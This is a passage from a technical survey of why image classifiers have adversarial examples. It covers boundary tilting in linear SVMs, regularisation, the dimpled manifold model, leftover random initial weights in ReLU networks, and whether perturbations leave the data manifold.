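Moving a point by a distance r changes its score by at most r‖**w**‖, so an adversary who moves the points by a total distance c can raise the total loss by at most c‖**w**‖, however c is divided among them. The adversary can reach this maximum. Since the data are not separable, at least one point is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss is already rising, and moving that point alone by the full distance c can raise its loss by exactly c‖**w**‖.

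The theorem covers a much weaker adversary than the one behind adversarial examples, because all the training points share a single budget. In the example above, with the boundary tilted to 87°, a shared budget of 0.1 can bring two of the hundred points to the boundary. An attacker who could move every point by 0.1 would make the classifier get all hundred wrong. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they think it is too pessimistic to model noise as a worst-case move of every point at once.

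Strong enough regularisation gives some protection against the stronger attacker. If each of m training points can move by ε, the total loss rises by at most mε‖**w**‖, so an SVM with c = mε minimises an upper bound on the attacked loss. With 6,000 training images and ε = 1, this requires c = 6,000. The bound can be very loose because it adds ε‖**w**‖ for every image, including those so far from the boundary that moving them by ε would not increase the loss.

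The appropriate penalty also depends on how the adversary's perturbation is measured. An L2 penalty corresponds to a limit on the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the same in every direction. If the limit is on the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one input feature, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the weights' magnitudes.

### Corrupted images and data piling

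An SVM trained on clean data for the half-noise problem has no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise. A classifier can only guess the labels of those images, so the lowest achievable error is 2.5%. They then trained one SVM with a soft margin, which tolerates some errors, and one with a hard margin, which tolerates none.

| | Soft margin | Hard margin |
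|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.2% | 0% |
| Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Deviation angle in degrees | 2.9° | 87.3° |
| Adversarial distance (L2) | 34 | 1.6 |
| The same distance per pixel (root mean square) | 0.34 | 0.016 |

The last two rows follow from the cosine formula and the class means. Crossing the boundary requires changing each pixel by about a third of the brightness range with the soft margin, and by about four grey levels out of 255 with the hard margin.

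A hyperplane can separate pure noise by label because the images have so many pixels. In 10,000 dimensions, some hyperplane separates any labelling of up to 10,001 points, provided the points are in general position. The hard-margin SVM found a direction that happened to separate the corrupted training images by label. The extra tilt only fitted this chance pattern, which doesn't appear in new corrupted images.

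The statisticians Marron and Todd had already described a similar effect in *Distance Weighted Discrimination* (2002, later published in revised form with Jeongyoun Ahn). They drew 20 points per class from normal distributions in 39 dimensions, with class means that differed only in the first coordinate. Once the number of dimensions reaches one fewer than the total number of points, there is a direction along which all the points in a class project onto the same value, which they called data piling. In their example, this direction was nearly at right angles to the true difference between the classes.

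The hard-margin SVM also piles up data, though less completely, because it maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, and many points end up tied for nearest. In a 200-dimensional example from *Another Look at DWD* (2015), 65 of 100 training points became support vectors, the points that determine the boundary. When most of the data sit at the margin, the average distance to the boundary is only slightly larger than the smallest distance. In the example with one bad point, which is an extreme case, all hundred points end up exactly 0.05 from the boundary.

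Tanay and Griffin say that this work inspired the boundary tilting idea. Marron and Todd were concerned with accuracy on new data, and they proposed a classifier that minimises the sum of the inverse distances to the boundary, so that every point has some influence on the boundary's direction. Piling does not always mean severe tilt. In their example, the SVM's weight vector stayed fairly close to the best direction even though many points had piled up at the margin.

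Tanay and Griffin corrupted some images because they thought overfitting was unlikely when a perfect classifier exists. Later theory suggests that fitting the data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues studied linear models with more dimensions than training examples. They considered only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged, as Vilucchio and colleagues later did.

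In linear regression, the error in the learned weights has two parts, one along the true weight vector and one perpendicular to it. An attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part. As the regularisation strength λ rises from zero, the perpendicular error falls faster than the parallel error grows. The two errors count equally on unperturbed inputs, and the best λ is zero. Under attack, the perpendicular error counts for more, and the best λ is positive. The best λ also grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

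This regression result is only indirect evidence about tilting, because an L2 penalty can improve a regression by shortening the weight vector, whereas a classifier's boundary depends on the vector's direction. The same researchers provide more direct evidence from classification. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 adversarially perturbed examples with 8,000 dimensions, and both an L2 penalty and early stopping gave lower error than the maximum-margin solution, with and without an attack. So noisy labels can cause harmful overfitting, but it can also occur without them.

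*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that, in some settings, a regression that fits its training data exactly approaches the best possible ordinary error while its error under attack grows without limit. The proof concerns particular ways of fitting the data, so other exact fits might be more robust.

### Regularisation and real digits

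Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven levels of regularisation, setting the parameter C to powers of ten from 0.00001 to 10. C multiplies the hinge loss instead of the penalty, so a higher C means weaker regularisation, the opposite of λ.

The deviation angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 of a right angle (4.3°) to 0.92 (83°). By the cosine formula, this brought the boundary about eight times closer to the data. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01, in the middle of the range, so the most accurate SVM on these images was far from the most tilted. At 0.1 and above, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. If the angle had grown exactly linearly, it would have been about 44° at C = 0.01, which would leave the adversarial distance at 72% of its maximum.

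To see where the weight vectors pointed, they removed the data's component along the nearest centroid direction and ran principal component analysis on what remained. They sorted the 783 remaining directions by variance into 27 groups of 29 and measured how much of each weight vector lay in each group.

| C | Where the weight vector deviates | Appearance of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | hardly at all | the difference between the average digits |
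| 0.0001 to 0.01 | mostly high-variance directions | smooth patterns |
| 0.1 to 10 | increasingly low-variance directions | random noise |

At C = 0.01, the weight in each group closely followed the standard deviation of the data in that group, which is direct evidence for the tilting mechanism in a trained classifier. As regularisation weakened, the SVM first used high-variance directions of the digit data, then low-variance ones as it began to fit the last difficult training images.

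In the 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment more broadly, training SVMs for all 45 pairs of digits on 3,000 images per class, with 81 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 million. Training error was lowest when λ was small, adversarial distance was greatest when λ was large, and test error was lowest in between.

The boundary tilted further for some pairs of digits than for others. Whether strong adversarial examples appeared depended on how hard the two digits were to separate. Tanay and Griffin contrast 7s and 9s, which are easily confused, with 0s and 1s, which are not. This fits the mechanism, since weak regularisation can cause tilt only if there are difficult images left to fit. Dimension alone does not explain the difference well, because every image has 784 pixels.

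### Three types of adversarial example

Only some tilt improves accuracy, so Tanay and Griffin classify adversarial examples by whether the tilt does. They plot every linear classifier by its deviation angle and error rate, and use two as reference points. One is the nearest centroid classifier, which has an angle of zero. The other, which they call the label boundary, has the smallest angle among the linear classifiers with the lowest achievable error rate.

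- **Type 0** adversarial examples affect the nearest centroid classifier itself. They are the unavoidable minimum for a linear classifier, as in the task with vertical and horizontal lines.
- **Type 1** adversarial examples affect classifiers with an angle no greater than that of the label boundary. They are the price of better accuracy.
- **Type 2** adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted further than the label boundary. Some less tilted classifier is at least as accurate, so the extra tilt gains nothing.

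On the 3s and 7s, they assign type 0 to the SVM with C = 0.00001, type 1 to those with C from 0.0001 to 0.01, and type 2 to the rest. They attribute types 0 and 1 to the limited flexibility of linear classifiers and type 2 to overfitting, which proper regularisation should prevent. They also suggest that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2, because those look like noise too.

The types do not measure how strong the adversarial examples are. In the half-noise problem with corrupted images, the nearest centroid classifier is also the label boundary, so any tilt counts as type 2. The soft-margin SVM, tilted by 2.9°, therefore has type 2 adversarial examples, though very weak ones. Type 1 examples can be very strong if the most accurate boundary is steeply tilted, which Tanay and Griffin accept is possible. The definition also depends only on the angle, so an inaccurate classifier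 that is less tilted than the label boundary counts as type 1 even if its tilt did not make it more accurate.

In practice, nobody knows where the label boundary is for real digits, so Tanay and Griffin had to estimate it from the classifiers they trained. Their results after preprocessing cast doubt on that estimate.

### When preprocessing changes the penalty

Practitioners often rescale data before training. Tanay and Griffin trained two SVMs on rescaled 3s and 7s. One was the whitened SVM mentioned earlier, and the other used pixelwise normalisation, which gives every pixel the same variance. For each, they chose the C with the best accuracy, and both SVMs were slightly more accurate than those trained on raw pixels. They then converted the weights back into pixel space to measure the angle.

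| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both SVMs were more tilted than any of the seven trained on raw pixels, even those with almost no regularisation. An attacker could change the normalised SVM's answer by altering pixels near the edge of the image, without touching the digit. For the whitened SVM, the perturbation had an L2 length of about 10⁻¹⁸. Numerical error had left a tiny amount of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening greatly magnified it. Even random noise could change this classifier's answers, yet it performed very well on ordinary digits. Tanay and Griffin note that leaving out components below some minimum variance would avoid the problem with whitening.

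The example with one bad point shows why a penalty stops working after rescaling. The second coordinate is zero for 99 of the 100 points, so its standard deviation is about 0.01. Normalisation divides by it and moves the bad point from (−1, 0.1) to about (−1, 10). Fitting the point now takes a second weight of 0.2 instead of 20, which adds 0.04λ to the penalty instead of 400λ. The SVM therefore fits the bad point whenever λ is below about 0.25, a threshold ten thousand times higher than before. In the original coordinates, the resulting boundary has the same 87° tilt as before.

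If a pixel has standard deviation σ, normalisation multiplies the penalty on its pixel-space weight by σ². The penalty therefore discourages tilt least in low-variance directions, where tilt brings the boundary closest to the data.

Normalisation leaves a linear SVM with the same set of possible boundaries and changes only the penalty on each. The gain in accuracy must therefore come from the lower penalty on using low-variance pixels, so at least some of those pixels seem to carry useful information about the digit.

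Xu and colleagues treat test images as disturbed copies of training images, and they observe that normalising features often improves accuracy because natural disturbances are larger in some directions than in others. An L2 penalty on normalised data protects against changes measured in standard deviations. That suits ordinary variation between handwritten digits, which seldom reaches the border pixels. But an attacker can change a border pixel as easily as any other, so the same penalty leaves the classifier vulnerable to attack.

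Tanay and Griffin conclude that L2 regularisation prevents type 2 adversarial examples only when the classifier works directly on pixel values. But their results also raise doubt about whether the normalised SVM's adversarial examples are type 2 at all. That SVM had 1.2% error, making it more accurate than any they had trained on raw pixels. Unless a less tilted classifier can match that, its tilt counts by their own definition as necessary for its accuracy. Such a classifier may well exist, and removing the weights on the faintest border pixels might produce one, but they don't report looking for it.

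The paper's claim that proper regularisation avoids the strongest adversarial examples holds for its SVMs on raw pixels, where the penalty and the attacker use the same measure of distance. When the two measures differ, test accuracy is not a reliable guide for choosing the penalty, because it can improve as the boundary moves closer to the data. Weight decay may have the same problem in deep networks, which apply most of their weights to features computed by earlier layers instead of to pixels.

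## Why trained networks keep their boundaries near the data

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so one angle describes its tilt everywhere. A network's boundary can bend, so it can run close to the data in many places while still classifying each image correctly. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argued that training produces this kind of boundary. Melamed and colleagues then proved, for a simple type of network, that its random initial weights can leave it vulnerable even when training goes well.

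### A sheet with dimples

Shamir and colleagues trained a network to separate red and blue clusters of points on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. The resulting decision boundary was nearly horizontal, not the vertical wall winding between the clusters that one might expect. It followed the sheet closely, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones. Shamir and colleagues call this picture the dimpled manifold model, where "manifold" refers to the data submanifold.

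In Shamir and colleagues' account, the boundary starts in a random position and quickly moves towards the data, a phase they call clinging. Suppose it passes well above a region that contains both colours, and the network labels everything below it blue. The network gets the red points wrong, so gradient descent pushes the boundary down at those points and leaves it in place at the blue ones. If the boundary starts below the data, gradient descent pushes it up at the blue points. In both cases it ends up closer to the data. A slower phase, dimpling, then bends the boundary just enough to pass on the correct side of each cluster.

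Shallow dimples are enough for confident classification if the score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the data. If it changes by 100 per unit of height, a dimple only 0.05 deep gives a score of 5, or 99% confidence. With such a steep slope, the boundary doesn't have to bend sharply, but an attacker needs a step of only 0.05.

Shamir and colleagues see Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary in the gap between two training points of different classes. If a red point and a blue point are 1 apart, and the boundary passes 0.05 below the red point and 0.05 above the blue one, it crosses the sheet at about 6°, a tilt of 84° from vertical.

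The synthetic experiments used a line of points in a square and a plane of points in a cube. The network had one hidden layer of 4,000 units and trained for 200 epochs. In plots, its boundary approaches the data within the first few epochs and then bends to fit the labels. Nobody can plot the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network this way, so Shamir and colleagues instead tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, but the boundary was already quite close to the images before training began, so in high dimensions clinging accounts for less of that closeness than the plots suggest.

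The model also offers an explanation for a strange result that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. In a two-class version of the experiment, they perturb pictures of cats until a network labels them guacamole, and pictures of guacamole until it labels them cats. A second network trained on only the perturbed pictures, with the wrong labels, still classifies many ordinary test pictures correctly.

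Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down and the guacamole up, each by 2ε. The second network has to label the lowered cats as guacamole, so its boundary passes ε above them, which is ε below where the cats started. By the same reasoning, it passes ε above the original guacamole, so the second boundary is where the first one was. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed the result to features that predict the label but that people don't notice, and Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible.

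### Are adversarial directions more perpendicular than chance?

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the data submanifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Varying those k numbers slightly gives a flat k-dimensional approximation of the submanifold around the image. They could then split an adversarial perturbation into a part along the submanifold and a part perpendicular to it.

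| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate submanifold (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Expected ratio for a random direction, √(n/k) | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the change in score from the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an on-manifold attack ÷ length of an unrestricted one | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

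The CIFAR-10 figures cover only planes and cars, and the ImageNet figures only goldfish and white sharks.

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the submanifold, but so are most random directions, because the submanifold takes up so few of the dimensions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations were more perpendicular than a random direction would be. Shamir and colleagues still count these results as strong support for their model.

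The last two rows add little independent evidence. Suppose the network is nearly linear around an image and the on-manifold part of its gradient is 1/R as long as the full gradient. An attack restricted to the submanifold then has to be R times as long as an unrestricted one, and the on-manifold part of an unrestricted attack contributes 1/R² of its effect. With the measured values of R, restricted attacks should be 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long, and the on-manifold part should contribute 7%, 3% and 3% of the effect. The measurements are close to these values.

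The results therefore suggest that the gradient points off the submanifold about as much as a random vector does. This is enough to make off-manifold attacks easy, but it doesn't show that training turns the gradient away from the submanifold, since random weights left over from initialization could produce much the same numbers.

### Objections to the dimples

Shamir et al. predict that adversarial training deepens the dimples, making the boundary bend more sharply. But Paiton et al. and Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. both measured flatter boundaries after adversarial training.

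The conflict is clearest for a boundary shaped like a sine wave, with dimples of depth h and a distance L between each dimple and the next rise. Its greatest curvature is π²h/L², so doubling the depth doubles the curvature unless the dimples also become wider. Adversarial training may well widen them, since Shamir and colleagues expect a boundary with deeper dimples to miss some small clusters, which would let neighbouring dimples merge. But the model fits the measurements only with that extra assumption.

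*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the dimpled model on different grounds, describing high curvature or sharp corners as essential to it. That seems wrong for the model as proposed. With h = 0.05 and L = 1, the sine-wave boundary has a radius of curvature of about 2 at its most curved point, forty times the depth of the dimple.

Bell and colleagues' measurements pose a more serious problem. They followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that the network VGG-16 labelled as another bird. At each point they measured how much Gaussian noise they could add while at least 70% of the noisy copies kept the point's label. This tolerance dropped sharply at the boundary, and they infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class. A dimple would curve the opposite way, because at the bottom of a dip below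 a red point the boundary rises on all sides, so blue takes up more than half of the surroundings. However, VGG-16 chooses between 1,000 classes, and the wrong bird's region could be small for other reasons.

Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which straight paths cross the boundary. Paths between two test images crossed it obliquely. Paths from test images to adversarial examples also crossed obliquely, but closer to perpendicular. The researchers suggest that this obliqueness may be related to vulnerability, which would make it a counterpart of tilt for curved boundaries. But in high dimensions, most paths would also cross a randomly oriented boundary at a shallow angle.

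In a June 2021 video, the YouTube commentator Yannic Kilcher rejected the dimpled manifold model and proposed a "Stretchy Feature Model" instead, according to Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

### Weights that training never changes

The hammer-blow argument is only an intuition about training, but Melamed and colleagues proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs and m hidden units, in which unit i has a weight vector **w**ᵢ and an output weight uᵢ. They assume that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, so the images have no component in the ℓ directions perpendicular to it. Each first-layer weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. Each output weight is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, so gradient descent trains only the first layer. The result holds for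 any number of training images and any arrangement of them within the subspace.

When the network trains on an image **x** with label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to **w**ᵢ is

L′(y·N(**x**)) · y · uᵢ · **x**

if unit i is active, and zero otherwise. Here L′ is the slope of the loss. Everything before **x** is a single number, so each update adds some multiple of a training image to **w**ᵢ. Adding up images from the subspace can only give another vector in the subspace. The part of **w**ᵢ that is perpendicular to the subspace therefore never changes.

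The simplest case is a corner pixel that is black in every training image. Its brightness is always zero, so its weights don't affect the output during training and stay at their random starting values. If an attacker brightens the pixel, those random weights affect the output.

These leftover weights determine how steeply the output changes when an image leaves the subspace. At an image with k active units, the off-subspace part of the gradient is the sum of uᵢ times the leftover part of **w**ᵢ over those units. The leftover weights affect neither training nor which units an image in the subspace activates, so they are still independent random numbers after training. Each of the ℓ components of the sum therefore has variance k/(md), and the squared length averages kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length is at least

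√(kℓ / (2md))

For images with 784 pixels whose data span 32 dimensions, ℓ = 752. If half the units are active, the off-subspace gradient is typically about 0.69, and the probability that it is below 0.49 is less than 10⁻²⁰. If the network's output is 1 and the slope stays the same, a step of about 2 in an unused direction is enough to change the label, while an all-white image, the longest possible, has length 28.

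### One direction for every image

The slope may change, because moving an image can switch units on or off. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that there is a perturbation that flips the output's sign. To push a positive output below zero, they add the leftover parts of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of all units with positive output weights. This raises the inputs of the negative-weight units and lowers those of the positive-weight units. For a negative output, they reverse the direction.

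The construction works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each unit responds strongly to its own leftover vector in the sum and only weakly to the others. The direction doesn't depend on the image, so the same perturbation, suitably scaled, can flip the label of any image in the subspace. The length it needs is at most

8√2 · |N(**x**)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

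where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights favour the wrong class. If the shares of such units and of unused directions stay fixed, this is a constant times the output. Training largely stops once the outputs are moderately large, because the slope of the loss falls exponentially. An image's length, on the other hand, grows as √d. For images near the margin, the perturbation thus becomes small compared with the image as d grows.

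The theorem requires many more unused directions than hidden units:

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d)

The condition allows at most three hidden units when d = 784 and ℓ = 752, and about 200 with the dimensions that Shamir and colleagues used for ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof.

The bound on the length is loose too. If a quarter of the units are active and favour the wrong class, it allows a perturbation whose length is 46 times the size of the output. For an output of 1, that is longer than any 784-pixel image. At the starting slope, with half the units active, the shared direction changes the output by about 0.49 per unit of length, so a step of about 2 should be enough. The theorem therefore shows how the attack scales in very high dimensions but gives little information about a network of ordinary size on MNIST.

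### Shrinking the leftover weights

An L2 penalty acts on every weight, whether or not the data use it. Melamed and colleagues add ½λ‖**w**‖² to the loss, where **w** contains all the first-layer weights. The gradient of this term is λ**w**. With step size η, each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, with the same probability as before, the off-subspace gradient is at most

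(1 − ηλ)ᵀ √(2kℓ / (md))

In the example with 784 pixels, let the step size be 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Each training step then removes a thousandth of each leftover weight, and after 5,000 steps only 0.67% remains. The gradient is at most about 0.007, compared with at least 0.49 without the penalty. With a gradient that small, an attacker would need to move the input by about 150 to cancel an output of 1, far beyond the valid pixel range.

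Starting with smaller weights has the same effect. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2). For 784 inputs, this is about forty times smaller than usual, and it lowers the bound in the example to 0.025.

Weight decay needs enough time to shrink the leftover weights. For their MNIST experiments, Shamir and colleagues trained a network with a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001, for 40 epochs in batches of 200 images. Over the resulting 12,000 steps on the 60,000 training images, the decay removes only about 1% of a weight that receives no other updates. Training with weight decay is therefore not evidence that the leftover weights have gone.

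In their experiments, Melamed and colleagues trained all the layers, a case their theorems don't cover. In the simplest experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learned the labels of seven points on a diagonal line in the plane. With default settings, the boundary passed close to the line, so a small step perpendicular to the line crossed the boundary. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding an L2 penalty with λ = 0.005, moved the boundary much further from the line. A five-layer network behaved similarly, and with smaller initial weights its boundary was almost perpendicular to the line.

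They also trained three-layer networks on two 784-dimensional datasets, one of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and one of MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. They scaled down the first layer's initial weights by various factors and attacked 200 points each time. Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to off-subspace and unrestricted attacks but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace, as would be expected if the leftover weights cause the off-subspace vulnerability.

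### Vulnerable without overfitting

Tanay attributes the tilt of a linear boundary to overfitting, but weights left over from initialization can tilt a boundary without overfitting. An SVM tilts strongly only when some training images are noisy or difficult, and it never tilts towards directions of zero variance, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. Melamed and colleagues' network is vulnerable in the directions the training images don't use, even when every training image is clean and easy to classify.

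The difference is clearest in a linear classifier that starts from random weights. With 784 inputs, 752 unused directions and starting weights of variance 1/784, the leftover part of the weight vector has a length of about 0.98. If training adds a useful part of length 1 that points from one class mean to the other, the deviation angle is 44°, even though the leftover part has no effect on any training or test image in the subspace. If training continues until the useful part has length 10, the angle falls to 6°. Further training therefore reduces this tilt but increases the tilt that comes from fitting the last few difficult images.

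Overfitting and leftover random weights also have different remedies. Removing mislabelled images would help the overfitted SVM but wouldn't change the leftover weights. Stopping training early can limit overfitting, but it also gives weight decay less time to shrink the leftover weights. A linear classifier would have no leftover weights if all its weights started at zero. A ReLU network can't start that way, because none of its units would learn.

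Real data rarely have directions with exactly zero variance. In a direction where the data vary slightly, the weights receive only small updates. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that this slow learning is a cause of adversarial examples. They illustrate this with a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less and distinguishes the rest.

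Gradient descent has to use a step size small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps the low-variance weights need grows with the ratio of the two variances. If wing length has 100 times the standard deviation of the beak feature, the beak weights need about 10,000 times as many steps. Meanwhile the loss may already be low, and the boundary may lie close to some of the data because the classifier relies too little on the low-variance feature, whereas an overfitted SVM relies on it too much.

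This account may also explain why adversarial training helps. Perturbed images vary in every direction the attack can use, so the low-variance weights receive larger updates. Adversarial training should also change the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe, because the perturbed images leave the subspace.

To test their account, Haldar and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images for far longer than usual. On MNIST, the loss was near zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising over 1,000 epochs. With an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, this accuracy reached about 80% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% accuracy under attack for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, compared with the 47% they cite for adversarial training. Networks with batch normalisation,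 a layer that rescales a network's internal signals, showed no such gains.

These figures need confirmation from attacks that don't rely on the gradient of the loss. PGD follows that gradient, and Burfitt and colleagues found that the gradient can vanish after very long training. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

### Deeper networks and curved data

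Part of Melamed and colleagues' argument carries over to deeper networks with all layers trained. If the first layer is fully connected, the layers above it affect only the number that multiplies the image in each update, so the first layer's leftover weights change only through weight decay. But training the later layers can amplify or dampen the effect of those weights. Melamed and colleagues' proof avoids this by keeping the output weights fixed.

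In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) study this problem for linear networks of any depth. They train the networks to reconstruct signals that lie in an unknown flat subspace from a smaller number of measurements. All layers are trained with weight decay, starting from ordinary random weights. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the network first learns to reconstruct the signals. Its response to off-subspace inputs then shrinks, while the reconstruction error may rise slightly. Stopping training as soon as the error levels off could therefore miss most of the protection.

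In experiments by Laus and colleagues, weight decay made a five-layer linear network considerably more robust to Gaussian noise. It also helped a ReLU network whose signals came from three different subspaces. But they studied reconstruction under random noise, which is an easier case than classification under adversarial attack.

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives bounds on robustness that depend on the size of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. It links more epochs to better accuracy on clean data but worse robustness, whereas Haldar and colleagues found that robustness improved with longer training. Both results can be right, because longer training may fit useful low-variance features or overfit, depending on the data.

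Most image classifiers have been convolutional networks, which raise another difficulty because their filters slide over the image and process small patches. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and patches from photographs probably vary at least a little in all 27 directions. If so, training would leave none of the filter's weights entirely unchanged.

Even so, these networks start out vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves this for random weights, using much the same argument that Bubeck and colleagues used for two-layer networks. The output is small but the gradient is not, and the gradient hardly changes over the distance needed to reverse the output's sign. Neither theorem covers trained networks.

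The largest gap in Melamed and colleagues' theorem is that it does not cover curved data. Suppose the data lie on a circle in a plane. At each point, the radial direction leaves the circle, but data elsewhere on the circle vary in that direction. The data therefore use both dimensions of the plane, so training can update every weight. Melamed and colleagues leave open the general question of when a network trained on a curved submanifold has small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to it. Their theorem applies exactly to the border pixels of MNIST that no digit reaches. Photographs have few such pixels, if any, and the theorem is at best an approximation for them.

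## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

Melamed and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to directions in which the data do not vary, and Tanay and Griffin to directions in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin also suspect that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from overfitting. If either account explains most adversarial examples, a typical perturbation should leave the data submanifold and contain nothing that helps to classify new images. Experiments support the first prediction, though partly because almost every direction leaves the submanifold. But many of the perturbations that standard attacks find do contain information that helps to classify new images.

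### Perpendicular to the data

The codimension of a submanifold is the number of input dimensions minus the submanifold's dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. An attacker who can move any image by up to ε can reach every point in a tube of radius ε around the submanifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, so a classifier can be right everywhere on the submanifold but wrong in much of the tube.

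They tested this on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one per class, in a plane inside a higher-dimensional space. As they added dimensions to that space, ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to attack. They also measured how many FGSM perturbations came within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the share expected if the perturbations pointed in random directions.

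| Codimension | FGSM perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | almost 100% |

At a codimension of 500, the perturbations are slightly less perpendicular to the data than expected by chance. The clearest departure from chance is at a codimension of 1, where the only perpendicular direction runs along the radius. The radius distinguishes the two classes, so a perturbation can be perpendicular to the data and still follow the most informative direction.

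High codimension doesn't make every classifier vulnerable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also placed two classes on parallel flat squares, 2 apart, and trained networks on perturbed points within 1 of each training point. They still found adversarial examples within that distance, and smaller perturbations were enough as the codimension rose. By their formula, the balls around the training points fill at most π/d of the tube around the squares in d dimensions, or 26% at a codimension of 10 and 0.6% at 500. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point made no errors on the same data, because the region closest to each training point extends far in the perpendicular directions. So codimension gives the attacker directions to try, but whether they lead to adversarial examples depends on where the classifier puts its boundary off the submanifold.

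*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses a dataset whose submanifold is known exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For each adversarial example, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image that these transformations could produce. They almost always got the original image back, so the perturbation had left the submanifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated the submanifold around each image by a flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. But random noise in 784 dimensions also has about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace, so the result for handwritten characters has the same weakness as the autoencoder measurements by Shamir and colleagues.

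Comparing two networks under the same attack is more informative, because chance would affect both equally. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) made this comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They passed each adversarial example through a type of autoencoder and estimated its distance from the submanifold as the distance between the example and its reconstruction. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the submanifold than those for standard networks, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still.

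Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so with less tilt the gradient would align more closely with the submanifold. They tested this on two normally distributed classes in the plane. A standard network's boundary was tilted along the low-variance direction, and training against a stronger attack removed more of the tilt.

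The measurements fit the conjecture, but the researchers didn't measure how much the images vary along the perturbations. Adversarial training should also change leftover random weights, and that change would affect the distances in much the same way. So the result supports the off-manifold view but doesn't show why the boundary was tilted.

### Errors that stay on the manifold

Adversarial examples also exist on the submanifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by training a generative network for each class and perturbing the short code from which it generates an image, instead of the pixels. The resulting image should still belong to the original class, to the extent that the generative network models that class accurately, but the classifier mislabels it. One such perturbation removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder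 to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually required a larger change in the pixels.

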